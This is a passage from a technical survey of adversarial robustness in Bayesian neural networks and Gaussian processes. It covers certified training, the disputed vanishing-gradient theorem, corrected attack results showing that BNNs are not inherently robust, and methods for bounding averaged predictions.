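Their training method, CIVET, also uses boxes. It first bounds the means and standard deviations that the encoder can produce for any input in T. It then builds a box that contains the code with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, under every distribution within those bounds. Finally, it bounds the decoder's error over the whole box. For a code of 32 numbers with a single fixed distribution, a 95% box extends only about 3.2 standard deviations on each side of the mean.

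All these steps are differentiable, so training can adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce the bound. CIVET uses boxes with probabilities of 65%, 80% and 95%, giving the most weight to the smallest box. The table compares it with standard training and adversarial training, which uses attacked inputs. FIRE estimates the state of a wireless channel. A higher signal-to-noise ratio is better for FIRE, while lower errors are better for the images.

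| Test | Standard training | Adversarial training | CIVET |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE, no attack | 17.79 dB | 17.40 dB | 15.82 dB |
| FIRE, certified for 25% perturbations | −2.35 dB | 3.17 dB | 13.88 dB |
| MNIST error, no attack | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | 0.0027 |
| MNIST error, certified for ε = 0.1 | 0.1426 | 0.0648 | 0.0089 |
| CIFAR10 error, no attack | 0.0041 | 0.0043 | 0.0062 |
| CIFAR10 error, certified for ε = 8/255 | 0.2098 | 0.0760 | 0.0153 |

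CIVET greatly improved the certified results but performed somewhat worse without an attack. Adversarial training sometimes did better against actual attacks, so CIVET's main advantage is in its certified results. In the CIFAR10 setting, CIVET took 296 minutes to train, compared with 45 for standard training and 68 for adversarial training. Using only the 95% box reduced CIVET's training time to 86 minutes but raised the certified error to 0.0219.

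CIVET guarantees that, for each perturbed input, the error stays below the certified level with at least 95% probability over the random code. This guarantee is pointwise, so it is weaker than a bound on φ. The 2026 smoothing method of Figueiredo and colleagues also gives a pointwise guarantee, and it handles random weights without building boxes around them.

A 2025 review by Xu and colleagues cites only two lines of work on certified guarantees for BNNs: the weight boxes from 2020 and the functional Lagrangian, a 2021 method by Berrada and colleagues. The functional Lagrangian turns certification into an optimisation problem that uses functions instead of the usual constant multipliers. The best possible functions would give an exact answer, but finding them may not be practical, and simpler functions give only a lower bound. Wicker and colleagues add that the method requires a posterior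 limited to a finite range of weights, which excludes an ordinary normal posterior unless its tails are cut off first.

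## Is the averaged prediction robust when the sampled functions are not?

The averaged prediction can be robust even when the sampled functions are not, because the changes an attack causes in their outputs may cancel in the average. For an exact GP, this cancellation can be proved for perturbations in directions in which the training data do not vary. Trained BNNs have gained little robustness from it. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) used correctly implemented attacks to cut the accuracy of one BNN's averaged prediction from 99% to below 1%.

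### How averaging cancels gradients

In the toy model f(x) = wx, positive and negative slopes cancel because w is symmetric around zero. Training data can produce the same effect. Suppose the running example has a second input, which was 0 in the only observation, so that f(0, 0) = 1. The posterior mean is then

m(x₁, x₂) = exp(−x₁²/2) · exp(−x₂²/2)

At the test input (1, 0), moving the second input by 0.1 lowers the mean by only 0.003. The sampled functions' slopes in that direction keep their prior standard deviation of 1, so 4.6% of the functions change by more than 0.2. With ten unused inputs and perturbations of length 0.1, 95% of the functions change by more than 0.2, while the mean still changes by 0.003.

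A real system averages a finite number of functions, n, and the leftover gradient shrinks as 1/√n. For the GP trained on 100 images of 784 pixels, the data don't constrain the slopes in at least 684 directions. An attacker who knew one sampled function needed to move the input by at most about 3.8% of its length. Averaging 100 such functions would make the gradient in those directions a tenth as long, and an attack that used only those directions would need to move the input by roughly 38% of its length.

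Averaging doesn't remove a slope that most of the functions share. At the example's first input, the mean slope is −0.607 no matter how many functions the system averages.

### The vanishing-gradient theorem

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that this cancellation protects BNNs in general. They assume that the inputs lie on a data manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. Their argument has four steps:

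1. With unlimited data and a large enough network, training reaches zero loss everywhere on the manifold.
2. Moving along the manifold then leaves the loss at zero, so any loss gradient must be perpendicular to it.
3. For each such network, another one fits the data equally well and has the opposite perpendicular gradient.
4. Under an uninformative prior, networks that fit equally well have equal posterior weight, so the gradients cancel.

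The second step applies equally to a single network, because the gradient of the squared error (f − y)² is 2(f − y)∇f, which is zero wherever the fit is exact. Suppose the correct output is 0 and a network outputs 100t at a distance t from the manifold. Its loss gradient is zero at t = 0, but its output is wrong by 10 at t = 0.1. A zero loss gradient is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and the gradient of the output is more informative.

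The fourth step also has a gap, because the existence of an opposite network doesn't guarantee that networks with opposite gradients have equal total weight. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this requirement and describe the 2020 paper's theorem as a conjecture. They then prove a version for the output gradient of GPs.

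The proof is short for the squared exponential kernel k. Suppose the test input x and all the training inputs xᵢ lie in one linear subspace, and v is a direction perpendicular to it. The slope of k(x, xᵢ) in direction v is proportional to v · (x − xᵢ), which is zero. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of these kernel values, so its slope in direction v is also zero. This holds for any labels and any number of training points.

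The full result rests on these assumptions:

- The training inputs and the test input lie in one linear subspace.
- The GP has a zero prior mean and a suitable kernel, such as one that depends only on the straight-line distance or the dot product between inputs.
- The prediction averages over the exact posterior.
- For a BNN, the network is infinitely wide and has independent normal priors on its weights and biases.

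The theorem's condition on the kernel is too broad. It allows kernels that depend on the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, each raised to the same power above 1, but the cancellation generally requires a power of 2. For the kernel exp(−|x₁ − x₁'|^1.5 − |x₂ − x₂'|^1.5) and data on the line x₂ = 2x₁, the mean slope perpendicular to the line is usually not zero. Giving each input coordinate its own length-scale, a common choice, can also prevent the cancellation.

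The step from GPs to networks also has a weakness, because the proof assumes that taking the gradient is a bounded operation. This doesn't follow from agreement between the outputs, since two functions can be close everywhere and still have very different slopes.

Even where the theorem holds, it does not cover directions inside the span of the training images. A pixel that is black in every image gives a protected direction, but MNIST has 60,000 training images and only 784 pixels, so the images can span most of the input space.

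Those directions include the ones that separate the classes. Suppose a GP with length-scale 1 and no noise has two training points 0.5 apart, one labelled +1 and the other −1. Moving 0.1 from the first point towards the second lowers the posterior mean from 1 to 0.61. The mean changes sign halfway between the points, and averaging can't remove this boundary because the data require it.

Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved manifolds, because for many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction. They also note that the variance of the perpendicular gradient is generally not zero, so the theorem does not rule out a high failure probability φ for the sampled functions.

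### Idealised models that admit uncertainty

An earlier argument relied on the model's uncertainty instead of cancelling gradients. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) gives two conditions. The model must be invariant to every transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged, such as shifting an image, and it must become uncertain quickly enough away from the training data and their transformed copies.

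The proof covers two-class models that output the correct probability, 1 or 0, at every training point. A prediction counts as confident if its probability is above 0.9 or below 0.1. Because the output is continuous, each training point has a ball around it in which the prediction stays confident and correct. The second condition requires high uncertainty outside all of these balls, which keeps the probability there between 0.1 and 0.9. So every input gets either a confident, correct prediction or an unconfident one.

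This establishes less than the title suggests. Gal and Smith count an input as adversarial only if the model is confident about it, so a perturbation that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.4 doesn't qualify, even though it changes the predicted label. The balls can also be arbitrarily small. The second condition already assumes much of the conclusion, since it rules out confident predictions wherever the first part of the proof can't guarantee they are correct.

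Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved that an idealised BNN exists. They also acknowledge that a GP with the wrong kernel could become uncertain too slowly or not at all. The invariance condition ensures that the model isn't robust merely because it is uncertain about everything except its training points, but for real images it is hard even to list the transformations that the model should ignore.

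They tested the idea on artificial digits for which they could calculate how likely each image was under the data distribution. A BNN trained with HMC was more uncertain about less likely images. Monte Carlo dropout left "holes", regions far from the data where the model was still confident. Combining several dropout models filled some of these holes.

### Experiments that seemed to confirm the protection

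In the same paper, an attack with ε = 0.1 changed the label for 14% of images with the HMC network and 52% with an ordinary one. At ε = 0.2, the figures were 32% and 97%. But the HMC network was more sensitive to random noise of the same size, which changed its label for 10% and 23% of images, compared with 3% for the ordinary network at both sizes. The attack also drew only one new network for each gradient calculation, so its estimate of how the average would respond was noisy.

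Carbone and colleagues attacked BNNs on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in the same format. They used 500 images, ε = 0.1 and 250 posterior samples for each gradient. The table shows accuracy under random noise, a one-step gradient attack and a gradient attack with several steps.

| Data and inference method | Random noise | Single-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
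| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, both attacks did less damage than noise. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished and the attacks no longer worked. The result may well show that the attacks failed, but it doesn't show that the predictions were robust. The noise stayed within the same ε, so the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST under the worst allowed perturbations could be at most 85%.

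Bortolussi and colleagues tested the cancellation more directly, with two inputs and data on the line x₁ = x₂. For networks with 512 hidden units, the average slope perpendicular to the line was 0.013 to 0.048 with HMC, depending on the assumed noise, compared with 0.123 for an ordinary network. This supports the theorem in a case that meets its geometric assumption. Along the line, the HMC predictions still had slopes of about 1.2 to 1.3.

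Their results for image classifiers with one hidden layer of 512 units were less extreme than those from 2020. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the HMC network resisted an iterative attack on 86% of test images, the variational network on 51% and the ordinary network on 33%. On Fashion MNIST with ε = 0.05, the figures were 64%, 58% and 41%.

They also trained more than 1,000 BNNs with different settings. With HMC, more accurate networks tended to be more robust, whereas more accurate ordinary networks tended to be less robust. However, the attack strength differed between the training methods, so we can't tell from these plots which method was most robust. Another attack, which used only the model's outputs, was also less effective against BNNs. But it estimates gradients from small differences in those outputs, so it could also fail if the outputs are numerically flat.

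### Testing the claim with working attacks

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind the robustness claims and found three problems in the experiments of Carbone and Bortolussi.

The code applied the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, to outputs that were already probabilities. With ten classes, this turns a 100% prediction into 23%, which distorts the loss that the attack tries to increase. The attack also averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, when it should have used the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction. Finally, very large scores caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many images.

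After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues obtained very different accuracies on MNIST:

| Inference method | Without attack | Single-step attack, as reported | Single-step attack, re-tested | Iterative attack, as reported | Iterative attack, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.9% | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

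The re-tested figures replace those in the 2020 paper. The 2022 paper's 86% for HMC comes from a different network, and Feng and colleagues don't list a corrected value for it.

They also trained new models. Besides HMC, dropout and variational inference over the weights, they tested function-space variational inference, a newer method that fits the distribution over functions more directly. The table shows the accuracy of four-layer convolutional networks before and after an iterative attack:

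| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Fashion MNIST, no attack | Fashion MNIST, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Variational inference, weights | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Variational inference, functions | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

On CIFAR10, with a larger network and ε = 8/255, the same attack reduced the accuracy of every tested method, including the ordinary network, to between 4% and 6%. The CIFAR10 tests didn't include HMC because it is too slow for networks of that size.

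Perturbations this large break almost any network that hasn't had special training, so BNNs could have a modest advantage that doesn't show up in the table. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at smaller ε and again found no significant difference. They cite as the first negative evidence a 2021 study by Blaas, which also found no difference between an HMC network and an ordinary one.

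A model could still be useful if it recognised attacked inputs and declined to classify them. Feng and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images equally, rejected the most uncertain ones, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Random rejection would score about 50%, and the worst possible score is 12.5%. Against an attack on both the label and the uncertainty, the three approximate methods scored 18% to 27% on MNIST, because they tended to reject clean images first. HMC scored 60%, slightly better than random, although Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing. On Fashion MNIST, HMC scored 41%.

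### Which parts of the theory survive?

Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments and the conclusion that real BNNs are inherently robust, but not the theory for infinite networks. A trained model can be vulnerable to attack even when a theorem about the exact average is true, and there are several possible reasons for this.

Real networks have finite width, their posteriors are approximate, and images don't lie in a small linear subspace. The theorem also covers the gradient only at points in the subspace. One step away from the subspace, the mean gradient may be nonzero, in which case an iterative attack can follow it. The attacker can also move in directions that the data span, where the theorem doesn't guarantee robustness even in the limit.

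The experiments don't show which of these reasons matters most. HMC also fails, so crude approximations such as dropout are unlikely to be the only cause, but a finite HMC chain still only approximates the posterior.

### Proving that an averaged classification is robust

An attack can show that a prediction is fragile, but not that it is robust. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2020) computes bounds on a GP classifier's averaged class probability that are guaranteed to hold across all of T.

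With two classes, a GP classifier turns a function value f into a probability σ(f), where σ rises from 0 to 1, and averages over the posterior:

π(x) = average of σ(f(x)) over the posterior

The exact posterior is not normal in classification, so the method uses a normal approximation with mean μ(x) and variance Σ(x). It then proceeds as follows:

1. Find guaranteed limits on μ(x) and Σ(x) over T.
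2. Divide the possible values of f into intervals.
3. For each interval, find the smallest probability that f(x) can have of falling in it, given the limits on μ and Σ.
4. Multiply that probability by the lowest value of σ in the interval, and add up the results to get a lower limit on π.
5. Split T into smaller regions and repeat until the lower limit is close enough to a value that π actually takes.

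The method computes the upper limit the same way, using the largest values. Blaas and colleagues prove that, if the division is fine enough, the method reaches any chosen tolerance in a finite number of steps. It can stop earlier and still give valid limits.

As an illustration, treat the running example's posterior as the approximation for a classifier with σ = Φ. Dividing the values of f only at zero gives a lower limit of 0.5 × 74% = 37%, which is valid but can't rule out a change of label. For this σ, the average has an exact formula:

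π(x) = Φ(μ(x) / √(1 + Σ(x)))

The averaged prediction ranges from 66% to 70% over T = [0.9, 1.1], so its label stays the same throughout T. This holds even though about 22% of the sampled functions are already negative at x* = 1.

Blaas and colleagues applied the method to a synthetic dataset with two inputs, to spam detection, and to telling the digits 3 and 8 apart. For the digits, they let only selected pixels change, because the splitting step can take time that grows exponentially with the number of changing inputs. With more than two classes, the computation also grows exponentially with the number of classes.

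In the synthetic example and both digit examples, the method found adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. On one digit, the attack failed even when it could change the selected pixels across their full range. Near the synthetic test point, the gradient pointed away from the decision boundary, so following it could never reach the other class. This happened in an ordinary GP classifier and was not caused by a bug in the attack's code.

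They then measured the difference between the highest and lowest class probability in T for 50 test points from each dataset. They compared Laplace's method, which fits a normal distribution around the posterior's peak, with expectation propagation (EP), which fits one by matching the posterior's mean and variance more globally. Models trained with EP were about five times as robust on the synthetic data and the digits, but only slightly more robust on spam.

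EP was also closer to a reference posterior from HMC:

| Dataset | Laplace, distance from HMC | EP, distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Spam | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The two approximations were almost equally accurate on spam, where their robustness also differed least. This fits the claim that a more accurate posterior gives a more robust average, but three datasets and two methods are too few to establish it. A classifier that gave every input a probability of 50% would get a perfect score on this measure, so the score needs to be read alongside accuracy. The HMC results of Feng and colleagues show that the pattern doesn't necessarily hold for neural networks.

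Patanè and colleagues' 2021 framework applies the same kind of search to regression, where the averaged prediction is the posterior mean. Limits on the mean are therefore enough to check whether the averaged prediction is robust. In the running example, the mean drop is at most 0.0612, well below δ = 0.2.

### Changes to a few inputs

An attacker may be able to change only a few parts of an input, such as a few words in an email, but alter them by any amount. Blaas and colleagues cite 2019 work by Smith, Grosse and colleagues that gives guarantees against such attacks for two-class GP classifiers.

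The squared exponential kernel shows why such guarantees are possible. If a test point differs from a training point of the other class by one length-scale in each of ten inputs, the kernel value between them is exp(−5), or 0.7%. An attacker who can change one input freely can raise this value to at most exp(−4.5), or 1.1%, because the other nine differences remain. Changing five inputs can raise it to at most 8.2%. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, so limits on these values also limit the mean.

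Blaas and colleagues object that the 2019 bounds use the mean and ignore the posterior variance. The variance affects the confidence of a prediction, but not its label if σ is symmetric, as Φ is, because the averaged probability is then above 50% exactly when the mean is positive. Bounds on the mean are therefore enough to guarantee the label.

### The posterior mean as a regularised fit

A GP's posterior mean is also the solution to a problem that doesn't mention probability. Kernel ridge regression chooses the function g that minimises

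Σ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))² + σ²‖g‖²

where ‖g‖ is the RKHS norm and σ² is the GP's noise variance. The solution is exactly the posterior mean, so any weakness of kernel ridge regression under attack is also a weakness of the GP's averaged prediction.

This gives a simple certificate for every test input at once:

|m(x) − m(x')| ≤ ‖m‖ · √(k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x'))

In the running example, ‖m‖ is 1, so no move of 0.1 can change the mean by more than 0.10. The actual change at x* = 1 is 0.06. For the two training points with opposite labels 0.5 apart, ‖m‖ is 4.1 and the limit is 0.41, close to the actual change of 0.39. Nearby points with different labels therefore make the average steep.

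A larger assumed noise variance flattens the mean but does not necessarily make its label more robust. With σ² = 0.1, the norm for these two points falls from 4.1 to 2.2, so the certificate almost halves. But the mean at the first training point also falls, from 1 to 0.54, and the mean still changes sign halfway between the points, so an attacker needs the same perturbation as before to change the label.

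### Building robustness into the posterior

One can change the inference so that fewer sampled functions are fragile, instead of relying on the average. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* does this with a robust posterior, which scores each observation under a worst-case perturbation of its input.

For example, suppose the model f(x) = wx is fitted to 100 observations at x = 0, all equal to 0, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They give no information about w, so the ordinary posterior is the same as the prior, and φ is 62% for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If each observation's input can move by up to 0.1, the worst squared error is 0.01w². Using this error in the likelihood reduces the standard deviation of w from 1 to about 0.1, and φ falls to about one in two million.

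The averaged prediction is zero in both cases, so a test of the average alone would show no improvement. The sampled functions are now robust because the robust likelihood penalises steep functions even where there are no measurements. The narrower posterior therefore partly reflects a preference for robustness rather than evidence in the data that the slope is small. If the true slope were 1, the robust posterior would give that value very little probability, while the ordinary posterior would still give it a plausible amount.
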